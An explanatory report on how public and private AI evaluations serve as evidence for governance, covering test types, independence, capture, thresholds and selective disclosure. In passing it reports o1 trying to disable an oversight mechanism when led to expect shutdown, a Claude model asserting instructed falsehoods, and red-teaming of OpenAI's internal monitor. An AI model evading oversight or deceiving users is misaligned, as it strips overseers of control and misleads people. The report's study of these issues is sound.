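# Public and Private AI Evaluations as Evidence for AI Governance

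## What AI evaluations are and what makes one public

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system. It may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, and governments increasingly consider the results when deciding what to require of a company. The company that built the model usually also chooses the tests, runs them and reports the findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards) and found that 68% were internal.

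*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues strongly that standardised public tests would serve governments better than tests that developers control. A standardised public test follows one written procedure for every model, and its methods and results are open to outsiders. The paper calls for publicly funded testing institutes modelled on NIST, the US standards agency, and legally insulated from the companies they test. Whether this would help depends a good deal on which part of a test becomes public.

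A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that models can be compared. For years, researchers used benchmarks mainly to find out whose model performed best. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, points out that they were not originally developed as safety tests. Governments later began using evaluations for that purpose. Britain started building a team of testers, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. In 2024, the EU's AI Act introduced a duty to evaluate general-purpose models for "systemic risks". By 2026, an Illinois statute, SB 315, required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). (An audit is usually broader than an evaluation and can cover a company's procedures as well as its model.) *Mapping General-Purpose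 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes governments that agree on requiring tests but mostly have not defined what counts as passing.

### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

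A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it could do several things. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that when standing instructions asked the model to assert a falsehood that looked fairly harmless, it complied more often than other recent Claude models. The model was able to refuse, so the test measured a tendency rather than an ability.

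Safeguard evaluations test the barriers that are meant to keep a user from getting a harmful answer. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer, because a model that refused all biology questions would be safe but not useful. The results depend heavily on which barriers are switched on. SecureBio ran BioTIER on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the outer safety filters off, and concluded that it could not tell from the results how accurately the finished product would refuse.

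In practice, the categories interfere with one another. A refused question usually earns no marks, so a model that refuses often can appear to lack knowledge. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the questions on another SecureBio test, which covers dangerous human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Anyone reading the uncorrected score would have mistaken the effect of its safeguards for a lack of capability.

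### One test from design to published number

Governments have started to write guidance on how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft guide with three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, goes into more detail. Anthropic's use of the virology test on Mythos 5.1 shows who makes the decisions at each stage.

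The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to define in advance exactly what they mean to measure, the "measurement construct", because this limits what anyone can later claim from the score. In this test, the construct is practical knowledge of virology methods that could be used for medicine or weapons. The designers left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material, and they also wrote the questions. People outside Anthropic therefore controlled both the definition and the questions, but Anthropic decided that this test, among all those it might have used, would count as evidence for its "CB-1" threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.

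The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Anthropic controlled this step and the ones after it. For several of its biology scores, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes a model refuse requests. It had also recently rewritten its code for the virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a helpful-only version and the ability to train the model further among the things an evaluator needs. If the model is closed, an outside tester can get these only from the developer.

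Multiple-choice tests are simple to score because people made most of the judgements when they wrote the answer key. Open-ended answers are harder to score. Often a second AI model marks them against a rubric, and people have to check a sample of its marks. For the virology test, Anthropic averaged the results of repeated trials and got 0.58.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the human expert average of 0.221, which Anthropic had set as the bar for a notable result. Two earlier Claude models scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the bar no longer distinguishes these models. The human average should also be read with care, since SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions in its tests. Anthropic concluded that the result, together with its other evidence, supported the view that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It was already treating earlier models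 as though they had crossed it, so the result mainly confirmed an existing decision.

The developer alone set the threshold and judged the result. This does not necessarily produce a lenient verdict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety framework, and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections before release. A government reading either document still has to rely on the company's judgment of where the threshold should be. The AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too young for a test result to certify that a model is safe, even when an independent body does the testing.

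The last step is the report, usually a system card, which the developer also writes. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 developer and third-party evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the testing. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for the access and resources behind the work, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The grades measure disclosure, so a well-run test could still score poorly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have proposed STREAM, a reporting standard under which developers would explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. It starts with chemical and biological benchmarks.

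SecureBio also ran the same virology test on the pre-release GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and recorded 52.0%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for a later OpenAI model. These scores cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 58%, because the two organisations used different set-ups, and Anthropic had changed one model's score by four points just by rewriting its own code. Standardising the evaluation would therefore require more than using the same questions.

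### Five questions inside one word

The virology test is public in some respects and private in others. Outsiders designed it, and either the developer or SecureBio runs it. The scores are published, while the test itself is shared among the big laboratories through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. Instead of labeling a test public or private, it is more useful to ask who designs it, who runs it, who pays for it, whether its questions are open, and whether its results are published.

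The institution that designs an evaluation is sometimes not the one that runs it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access needed to run it. It describes an international exercise in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the documents do not show Kenya running any model. Contributing to the test's content would not by itself have let Kenya's researchers repeat the test or check the result.

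Evaluators are usually classed as first-, second- or third-party. A first-party evaluator is the developer itself. A second-party evaluator has a customer's interest in the model, such as a government agency that checks a system before buying it. Third-party evaluators are outside the sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term for firms that the developer hires, testers that a government appoints or employs, and academics, journalists or campaigners who choose their own targets. The hired firms fit this category awkwardly because their client is the company under test, which may want a severe examination or may just want results that look good. Under a stricter definition, these firms are the developer's contractors, and only organisations that are neither developer nor contractor count as third-party evaluators.

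*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private specialists in outside testing. It also names the government bodies AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It describes evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly states that outside testing typically happens when a company opts in or commissions and pays for the work.

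Three typical tests look like this when each of the five questions gets its own answer.

| | Developer's internal test | Open academic benchmark | Classified government test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | The developer | University researchers, sometimes with companies | A government body |
| Who runs it? | The developer's staff | Anyone with access to the model, often the developer | Government testers, on a model the developer supplies |
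| Who pays? | The developer | Research funders for the design; whoever runs it for the computing | Taxpayers |
| Are the questions open? | No | Yes | No |
| Are the results published? | If the developer chooses | Usually, in papers and on leaderboards | If the government chooses |

Companies build internal tests to compare successive versions of a model. MMLU, a widely used test of language understanding, is an open academic benchmark. The tasks that US policy sets for government include building and maintaining national-security evaluations (NIST, 2026).

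Public questions and independence from the developer are separate benefits, and a test can have either without the other. Outsiders can see equally little of the internal test and the classified one, but the tested company has no hand in designing or scoring the classified test, and that difference matters most to a regulator. Everyone can read the academic benchmark, including the people who assemble training data, and questions that end up in that data inflate the score (contamination). The developer may also run the benchmark and report the score itself. In July 2026 NIST announced a voluntary programme with a mixed design, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which a public agency tests models on data that their makers have not seen.

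### Capture, error and ordinary bias

People who call for public tests worry about capture, in which an evaluator or an evaluation is steered, intentionally or not, towards the interests of the party being evaluated. Adan and colleagues draw on researcher Meredith Whittaker's idea of "structural capture", in which people who depend on a company's resources feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might lead the company to withdraw their access. For example, an evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model may phrase a bad result gently and sincerely think the wording is fair.

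Many tests are faulty because of honest error rather than capture. Anthropic reports one example, an automated test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. The grading can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus, so a score can be too low or too high.

Ordinary bias skews results in one direction, for reasons unrelated to the company's interests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards skills that a machine can easily mark and away from the ones they care about. This distorts the results for every company's models.

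Capture differs from other evaluation faults in its cause, which can't be determined from the score alone. A rushed academic might put little effort into elicitation and so underrate a dangerous capability. A developer with a launch date might do the same, but would also benefit from the low score. To tell these cases apart, one has to know who made the choices and whether they made them before or after seeing the results. The AI Security Institute therefore settles its methods, its scoring rules and the general form of its headline claims before it starts work on a model, a practice called preregistration. It doesn't preregister the final prompts and settings, because the testers tune them once they have access to the model.

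## Whether AI rules need a shared body of test results

Many proposed AI laws would apply stricter rules to riskier models. Someone then has to decide how risky a particular model is, and test results seem an obvious basis for that decision. The argument for a shared body of results runs like this:

1. A rule that takes effect when a model becomes risky enough needs a measure of risk.
2. The measure must be comparable across developers, and outsiders must be able to check it.
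3. Results that developers control are neither comparable nor checkable.
4. Governments therefore lack the evidence base that such rules need.

The conclusion covers only rules that depend on a model's risk. Several critics of the argument would start with rules that apply whatever the risk.

### Decisions that already rest on tests

Companies' safety frameworks make the most use of tests. In these documents, developers describe how they will manage severe risks as their models improve. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and monitor the model's use in real time.

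These commitments affect releases. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), OpenAI could release o1-preview, an early reasoning model, because it had rated the model's risk as "medium", the highest rating its framework then allowed for a released model. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

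Regulators have relied less on test results. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to assess with tools including benchmarks. In 2024 Apollo Research pointed out that nobody had yet specified which capabilities these were. The Act also uses a simpler threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found that as of January 2025 most thresholds written specifically for AI used training computation.

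### Whether a score can stand for risk

The reliance on computation suggests that a rule can single out certain models without measuring their risk directly. Bommasani and colleagues describe four properties that a threshold could use: the size of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's test results, and its impact, such as the number of people who use it. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, but it gets final test results only once the model is finished and learns about impact only after release. A duty that should apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, can hardly depend on the finished model's test results.

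Computation is a crude substitute, though, because two models trained with the same amount of it can differ greatly in what they can do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule, and they consider test results suitable for a rule meant to prevent misuse of a particular dangerous ability. So the claim that risk-based rules need a measure of risk holds best for rules about specific capabilities.

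Tests may not measure that risk well. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine what a developer has to assume when it concludes from tests that a model is safe. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, designs simpler "proxy" tasks to stand for the dangerous ones, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model fails, the developer infers that it lacks the dangerous ability. That inference requires three things to be true:

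- The evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm.
- A model that cannot do the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task either.
- The evaluators have obtained the model's best performance.

If a model fails a test of writing malicious code but could break into a computer system by persuading an employee to reveal a password, the failure is weak evidence of safety, because the harm doesn't require the proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, partly because testers can give themselves more access to the model than an ordinary attacker would have. They see no current way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human had considered. Predicting the abilities of future models requires further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough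 for a developer to stop.

A model's success on a test is easier to interpret, but it can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the finding that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. In 2024, Apollo Research used a similar term, "evals gap", for a shortage of good tests. Its staff found that people in the field generally regarded existing tests as spot checks, and that a small team could need months to build one good set. They gave the example of SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 software problems that researchers used as a proxy for autonomy. Many of its problems later turned out to be impossible to solve or too vaguely worded, so the published scores were misleading.

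More money and staff could remedy a shortage of tests but would not necessarily make the tests better at predicting what happens after release. Apollo Research also expected companies to make high-stakes decisions with whatever tests existed at the time, and the 2025 releases confirm this.

### Comparable results, and who can check them

The companies' frameworks have no common scale. Bengio and colleagues compare frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and the same word could have quite different consequences:

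| Developer | What triggers stricter treatment | What the framework then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" rating | Safeguards and security controls |
| Meta | A "High" rating | No release |
| Microsoft | A "High" or "Critical" rating | Further review and mitigations |
| NVIDIA | The top score on a five-point scale | A detailed risk assessment, approved by a body such as the company's own ethics committee |
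| xAI | Scores on public benchmarks | Heightened safeguards in high-risk scenarios |

A regulator could not base one law for many companies on these ratings, because every company would have to measure the same thing in the same way. That takes more than using the same questions, as the virology test showed. Comparability matters less when a company is only deciding whether its new model is more dangerous than its last one.

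Results that a developer controls can still be useful evidence, but they are hard to check and even harder to compare. In February 2025 Anthropic publicly warned, based on its own tests, of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic or any other company had seen warnings that it did not publish.

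Bommasani and colleagues argue for adding third-party evaluators. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, many more than any developer employs. They come from a wider range of disciplines and backgrounds, so they notice different problems. They also have no commercial tie to the company. But developers' terms of service often prohibit this testing. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", meaning protection from account bans and lawsuits for people who test models in good faith.

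Thousands of people using their own methods will find problems that a fixed test would miss, which is a good reason for independent evaluation. But a regulator could not use their findings to rank two models, because the results would not be comparable.

The California report supports independent checking with two histories. From the late 1960s, oil companies and their trade association had research linking fossil fuels to global warming, and ExxonMobil's researchers projected later warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. In public, the industry emphasised uncertainty. An outside assessor might have revealed the difference. The other history concerns tobacco, and it fits the argument less well. Published studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, yet the first US regulation, a single line of warning on cigarette packets, came in 1966. Independent evidence was available for at least a decade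 before it had even this modest effect. (Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.)

Someone also has to work out what a collection of results means. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates producing evidence from synthesising it and from forming a scientific consensus. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, though important facts are still missing, and the report series led by Bengio synthesises it. Bommasani found no established process for forming a consensus and proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, create one. It would be modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, whose authors try to agree through discussion and use standard terms for likelihood where they cannot. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, as Bommasani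 acknowledges, so its consensus might face the same suspicion as the companies' own tests. The proposal predates the UN's creation of a scientific panel on AI.

### The case against waiting for evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see the veto as part of a broader demand for more evidence before governments regulate. They value evidence highly but object to a standard so demanding that it blocks the rules that would produce the evidence.

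They first argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A researcher can count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to detect and persists after training has removed the obvious kind. A good record can also hide the risk of a rare disaster, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

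Casper and colleagues' central distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, such as registering advanced models with the government, documenting security measures and reporting serious incidents. Two of the goals concern risk assessments, but even these require a developer only to report its findings, not to reach a passing score.

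Critics might object that 15 sets of paperwork would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that documentation costs less than restrictions, and that the big developers have already promised some of the most demanding measures. Their answer is convincing for registration, where including too many companies mainly means some unnecessary forms, but less convincing for independent risk assessments, which take money, staff and access to the model. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

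One of their main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. They call its proposed milestones too vague to act on and point out that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. Its high standard of evidence was meant for "highly committal policy", so most process rules would not need to meet it.

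The two sides moved closer in the California report, which Newsom commissioned after the veto and several of the same 17 researchers helped write. It recommends disclosure, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, partly because these would generate evidence. It also counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause great harm.

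People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what a company may build or release. Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden on the developer, which would have to stop development if it could not justify the assumptions behind its tests. Under the standard in the 2024 article, a regulator that lacked evidence could not impose restrictions.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups contained more than nine. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. The counts don't measure the quality of the citations, and trade associations, which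 often speak for businesses, cited considerably more than the businesses did. Even so, the counts give little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature through public comments.

### Political problems with using tests

Even sound tests can work badly as a policy tool. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht considers trustworthy evaluations essential because safety rules would otherwise have to use blunter measures, but has four worries about their political future.

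One problem is that evaluators have close ties to the AI safety movement. Many testing organisations receive money from the same funders as the policy groups that campaign for more testing, so opponents can accuse the movement of creating work for itself. Dan Hendrycks, for example, helped draft SB 1047 and was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it had already cost political support. Leicht would like evaluators to become ordinary businesses without a policy mission, while government institutes and civil society groups decide which tests to order. That would separate testing from campaigning, though evaluators would also have an incentive to please their clients.

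Leicht also worries that evaluators have incentives to produce less useful tests. News that a model can do something frightening attracts attention, and almost as much if the model does it 1% of the time as 50%. Developers may welcome such results because they make a product look powerful. Measurements of how often a model misbehaves in normal use attract less attention, even though a regulator may need them more. This complicates the usual assumption that a developer's alarming results are credible because they go against its interests.

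People can also misread test results. Leicht compares many results to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. In one test that the California report describes, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when it had been led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Someone already worried about AI will notice the attempt to escape oversight, while a sceptic will notice that the testers arranged the situation. Publishing the methods would let both check the result, but they could still disagree about what it means for a release threshold.

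Finally, Leicht worries that people will get used to doing nothing. If companies keep publishing alarming results and releasing the models anyway, and no disaster follows, later warnings will be easier to dismiss. Leicht wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release at all, and to state whether it concerns the present model or a trend. Leicht wrote that concerning results had no tangible effect on deployment, but several companies have since strengthened safeguards in response to tests. However, a bad result still has no agreed consequence where a government has not defined what counts as a pass.

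### Evidence that does not come from tests

Incident reports record harm that has happened or nearly happened. They can capture harms nobody predicted, whereas a test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. NASA runs such a reporting system for aviation, collecting confidential safety reports on behalf of the US regulator. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues suggest mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports do not bury important ones.

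People under-report to such systems even where the law requires them to report, as has happened with vaccine reactions, and officials need the staff to investigate. A more fundamental weakness is that reports arrive after the event, which is acceptable for a frequent, modest harm like a faulty medical answer but much less so for a biological attack.

Usage data shows what people do with a model. Anthropic's Economic Index, which groups users' requests by subject, found that people used Claude mainly for software development and technical writing. Usage data also helps in interpreting incidents, since 100 reports imply a much higher incident rate for a product with a thousand users than for one with a hundred million. But the data is scarce. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 15% for information about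 their models' impact after release. Even complete data might reveal little about the few users who intend serious harm, because they have reason to hide what they are doing. It also cannot reveal a model's ability that nobody has used yet.

Inspecting a company's practices can show whether staff followed the safety framework, who approved a release, and how well the company protects its models from theft. An inspector can find that a company skipped a promised test without knowing what the result would have been. As of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies were following their frameworks, and no standardised external audits. But inspection cannot establish how dangerous a model is, and a company might follow every step of a poorly designed framework.

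For severe harms that have not yet happened, none of these sources can fully replace tests. Simulations and expert analysis can help, but they also depend on some estimate of what the model can do.

### Rules that need no test score

A law that bans the release of models above a certain level of capability cannot work without a test, but many other rules can. A disclosure rule might require a developer to publish its safety framework, describe its security measures or explain where its training data came from. The regulator only has to check whether the developer published the information and whether it is true. Disclosure may still achieve little if nobody uses the information, and Bommasani and colleagues warn of "transparency washing", in which publishing documents takes the place of real change.

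Whistleblower protection helps establish whether a company's published account is true, because employees may know that it is false. But many existing protections apply to reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well, and ask whether contractors should have the same protection as employees.

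Liability lets courts deal with harm after it occurs, whether or not anyone tested the product. It can be powerful but very slow. The main US tobacco settlement came in 1998, more than 40 years after the early studies on lung cancer, and required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage companies from creating evidence. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice against putting engineers' safety concerns in emails, since an opposing lawyer could use them in court. They therefore propose requiring developers to document risks and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors.

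## How developers can shape the tests of their own models

A developer that wants a favourable result seldom needs to falsify anything, because it can decide which dangers to test for, who runs the tests, how much access the testers get, how much effort they make, where to set the threshold and which findings to publish. Someone has to make these decisions, and a developer may make all of them in good faith. Evidence that a company could have influenced a test is therefore much weaker than evidence that it did, and most of the published criticism concerns what companies could do.

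*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is the most systematic count of who does the testing. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers ran most of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 to everyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear across different developers' cards, and developers fund some of the organisations that help to evaluate them. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the outside testing, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

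The study covers only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose. Its 519 tests exclude any that a developer ran but left out of its system card, and it also misses undisclosed donors. The true share of internal tests could well be higher, because companies have more opportunity to withhold their own tests than other people's. The count also gives a small automated test the same weight as months of expert work, so it does not show how far a release decision depended on internal results. The study contains no evidence that any particular result was wrong.

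Concentrated funding is easy to find in the accounts of individual organizations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists more than $34 million from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, since March 2025 on its *Funders* page, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Depending on a donor is different from depending on a developer, but less so if the donor has invested in one.

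### Choosing the risks and the tests

Developers can affect how safe their models appear by choosing which risks to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They planned for categories they had chosen in advance, such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. These categories are sensible, but a danger outside them might go untested until it caused harm.

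The scores measure written commitments, so a company may test more widely than it promises in its framework. The field's youth only partly explains the low scores, because a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, while the median score was 18%.

Developers can choose tests strategically partly because nobody has agreed which tests are the right ones. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) contrast AI evaluations with technical standards, which are written procedures that experts have agreed on, usually through a recognised body with rules about who takes part. In older industries the standard comes first, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. AI companies often publish evaluations with no agreed standard behind them, yet companies and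 governments talk about these evaluations as though they had the same authority. The company that sells a model may therefore design the test, promote it, and cite the score both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

One of their examples is Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for public money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation while keeping industry's technical experts at the centre. But Amodei also said that the money was needed to make a testing regime effective, which sounds more like preparing for regulation than avoiding it. The essay argues persuasively that people use the language of standards loosely, but it does not trace any published score to a company's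 self-interested choice of test.

Abdu and Jacobs don't think that turning evaluations into standards would remove the problem either. Companies have captured standards bodies too, for example by pushing for complicated standards that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Abdu and Jacobs want governments to make sure that standards exist before the evaluations that check them, and that someone represents the public while both are being discussed.

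Developers can narrow their testing out of commercial habit, without wanting to hide a danger. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told the news site Axios that many evaluations leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities and how much its responses vary between prompts. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has an interest in finding existing tests inadequate. Lawmakers can also set the scope of testing badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Bogen and colleagues, describes a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. So a conspicuous gap in a test is not, on its own, a sign that the developer put it there.

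### Choosing the evaluator and what it can see

If companies can choose their evaluators and decline to invite them back, lenient evaluators may get more work than strict ones. Anthropic's arrangements in autumn 2026 show how much of this choice belongs to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named three evaluators: SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Anthropic also stated its own criteria for independence, under which an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one client's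 fee, but it still has an incentive to please that client.

METR's experience is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that developers will drop evaluators who criticize them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that October. This is only one case, however, and a less prominent evaluator might reasonably expect different treatment.

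An evaluator's access matters as much as the choice of evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. They could test a model's answers, but could not easily judge whether the company would notice if a model used by its own staff began to misbehave. In 2026, one employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its publications. They could not have done this with access only to the finished model.

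Developers usually decide the timing too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on its members' practices, describes developers bringing in outsiders at the "times and depths" most likely to produce meaningful results. An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often difficult to get, and that supplying them could expose company secrets or dangerous techniques. These are legitimate reasons to refuse, but a developer could also use them as excuses, and the outsider would have no good way to tell the difference.

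Outside testing is mostly voluntary, and few developers take part, so the published record may overrepresent the companies most willing to allow it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes most assessments as tests of models rather than of the companies' security or management.

### How hard to try, and what counts as dangerous

Companies have good reason to get their models' best performance on a coding benchmark, because customers will see the score. On a test of weapons knowledge, a high score may mean costly safeguards and a delayed release, so companies have no commercial reason to make the extra effort. A tester can then stop early and truthfully report that the model failed. Small changes to a test can also affect the score. One model's virology score changed by four points when Anthropic rewrote its test code, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that people who repeat a test sometimes find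 it surprisingly sensitive to slight changes in the prompt. Developers could therefore influence their results, though this evidence doesn't show that any have done so. A developer can also choose the more demanding option, as Anthropic did when it used a version of its model without refusal training.

Developers have even more latitude in choosing thresholds. All 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', and if every company does that, they can all loosen their standards together.

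Companies also weakened some commitments between versions of their frameworks, with no clear justification. A company may have learned that its old threshold was badly designed, or seen that its next model would cross it. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell which without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

Even with a fixed threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models, as they stood in mid-July, was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which was set to give notice before the danger became serious. A company can therefore be right that risk is low but wrong about whether its models have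 crossed the threshold that its safety framework uses to decide when stricter measures begin.

### What reaches the public

Suppose a company runs ten independent tests of the same trait, and each has a one-in-ten chance of making the model look much safer than it is. The chance of at least one such result is about 65%. If the company publishes only that result, readers will be misled even though the number is accurate. Selective publication can also exaggerate a model's abilities. Leicht thinks developers have been skilful at promoting mildly frightening capability results through the access they give evaluators and what they feature in system cards.

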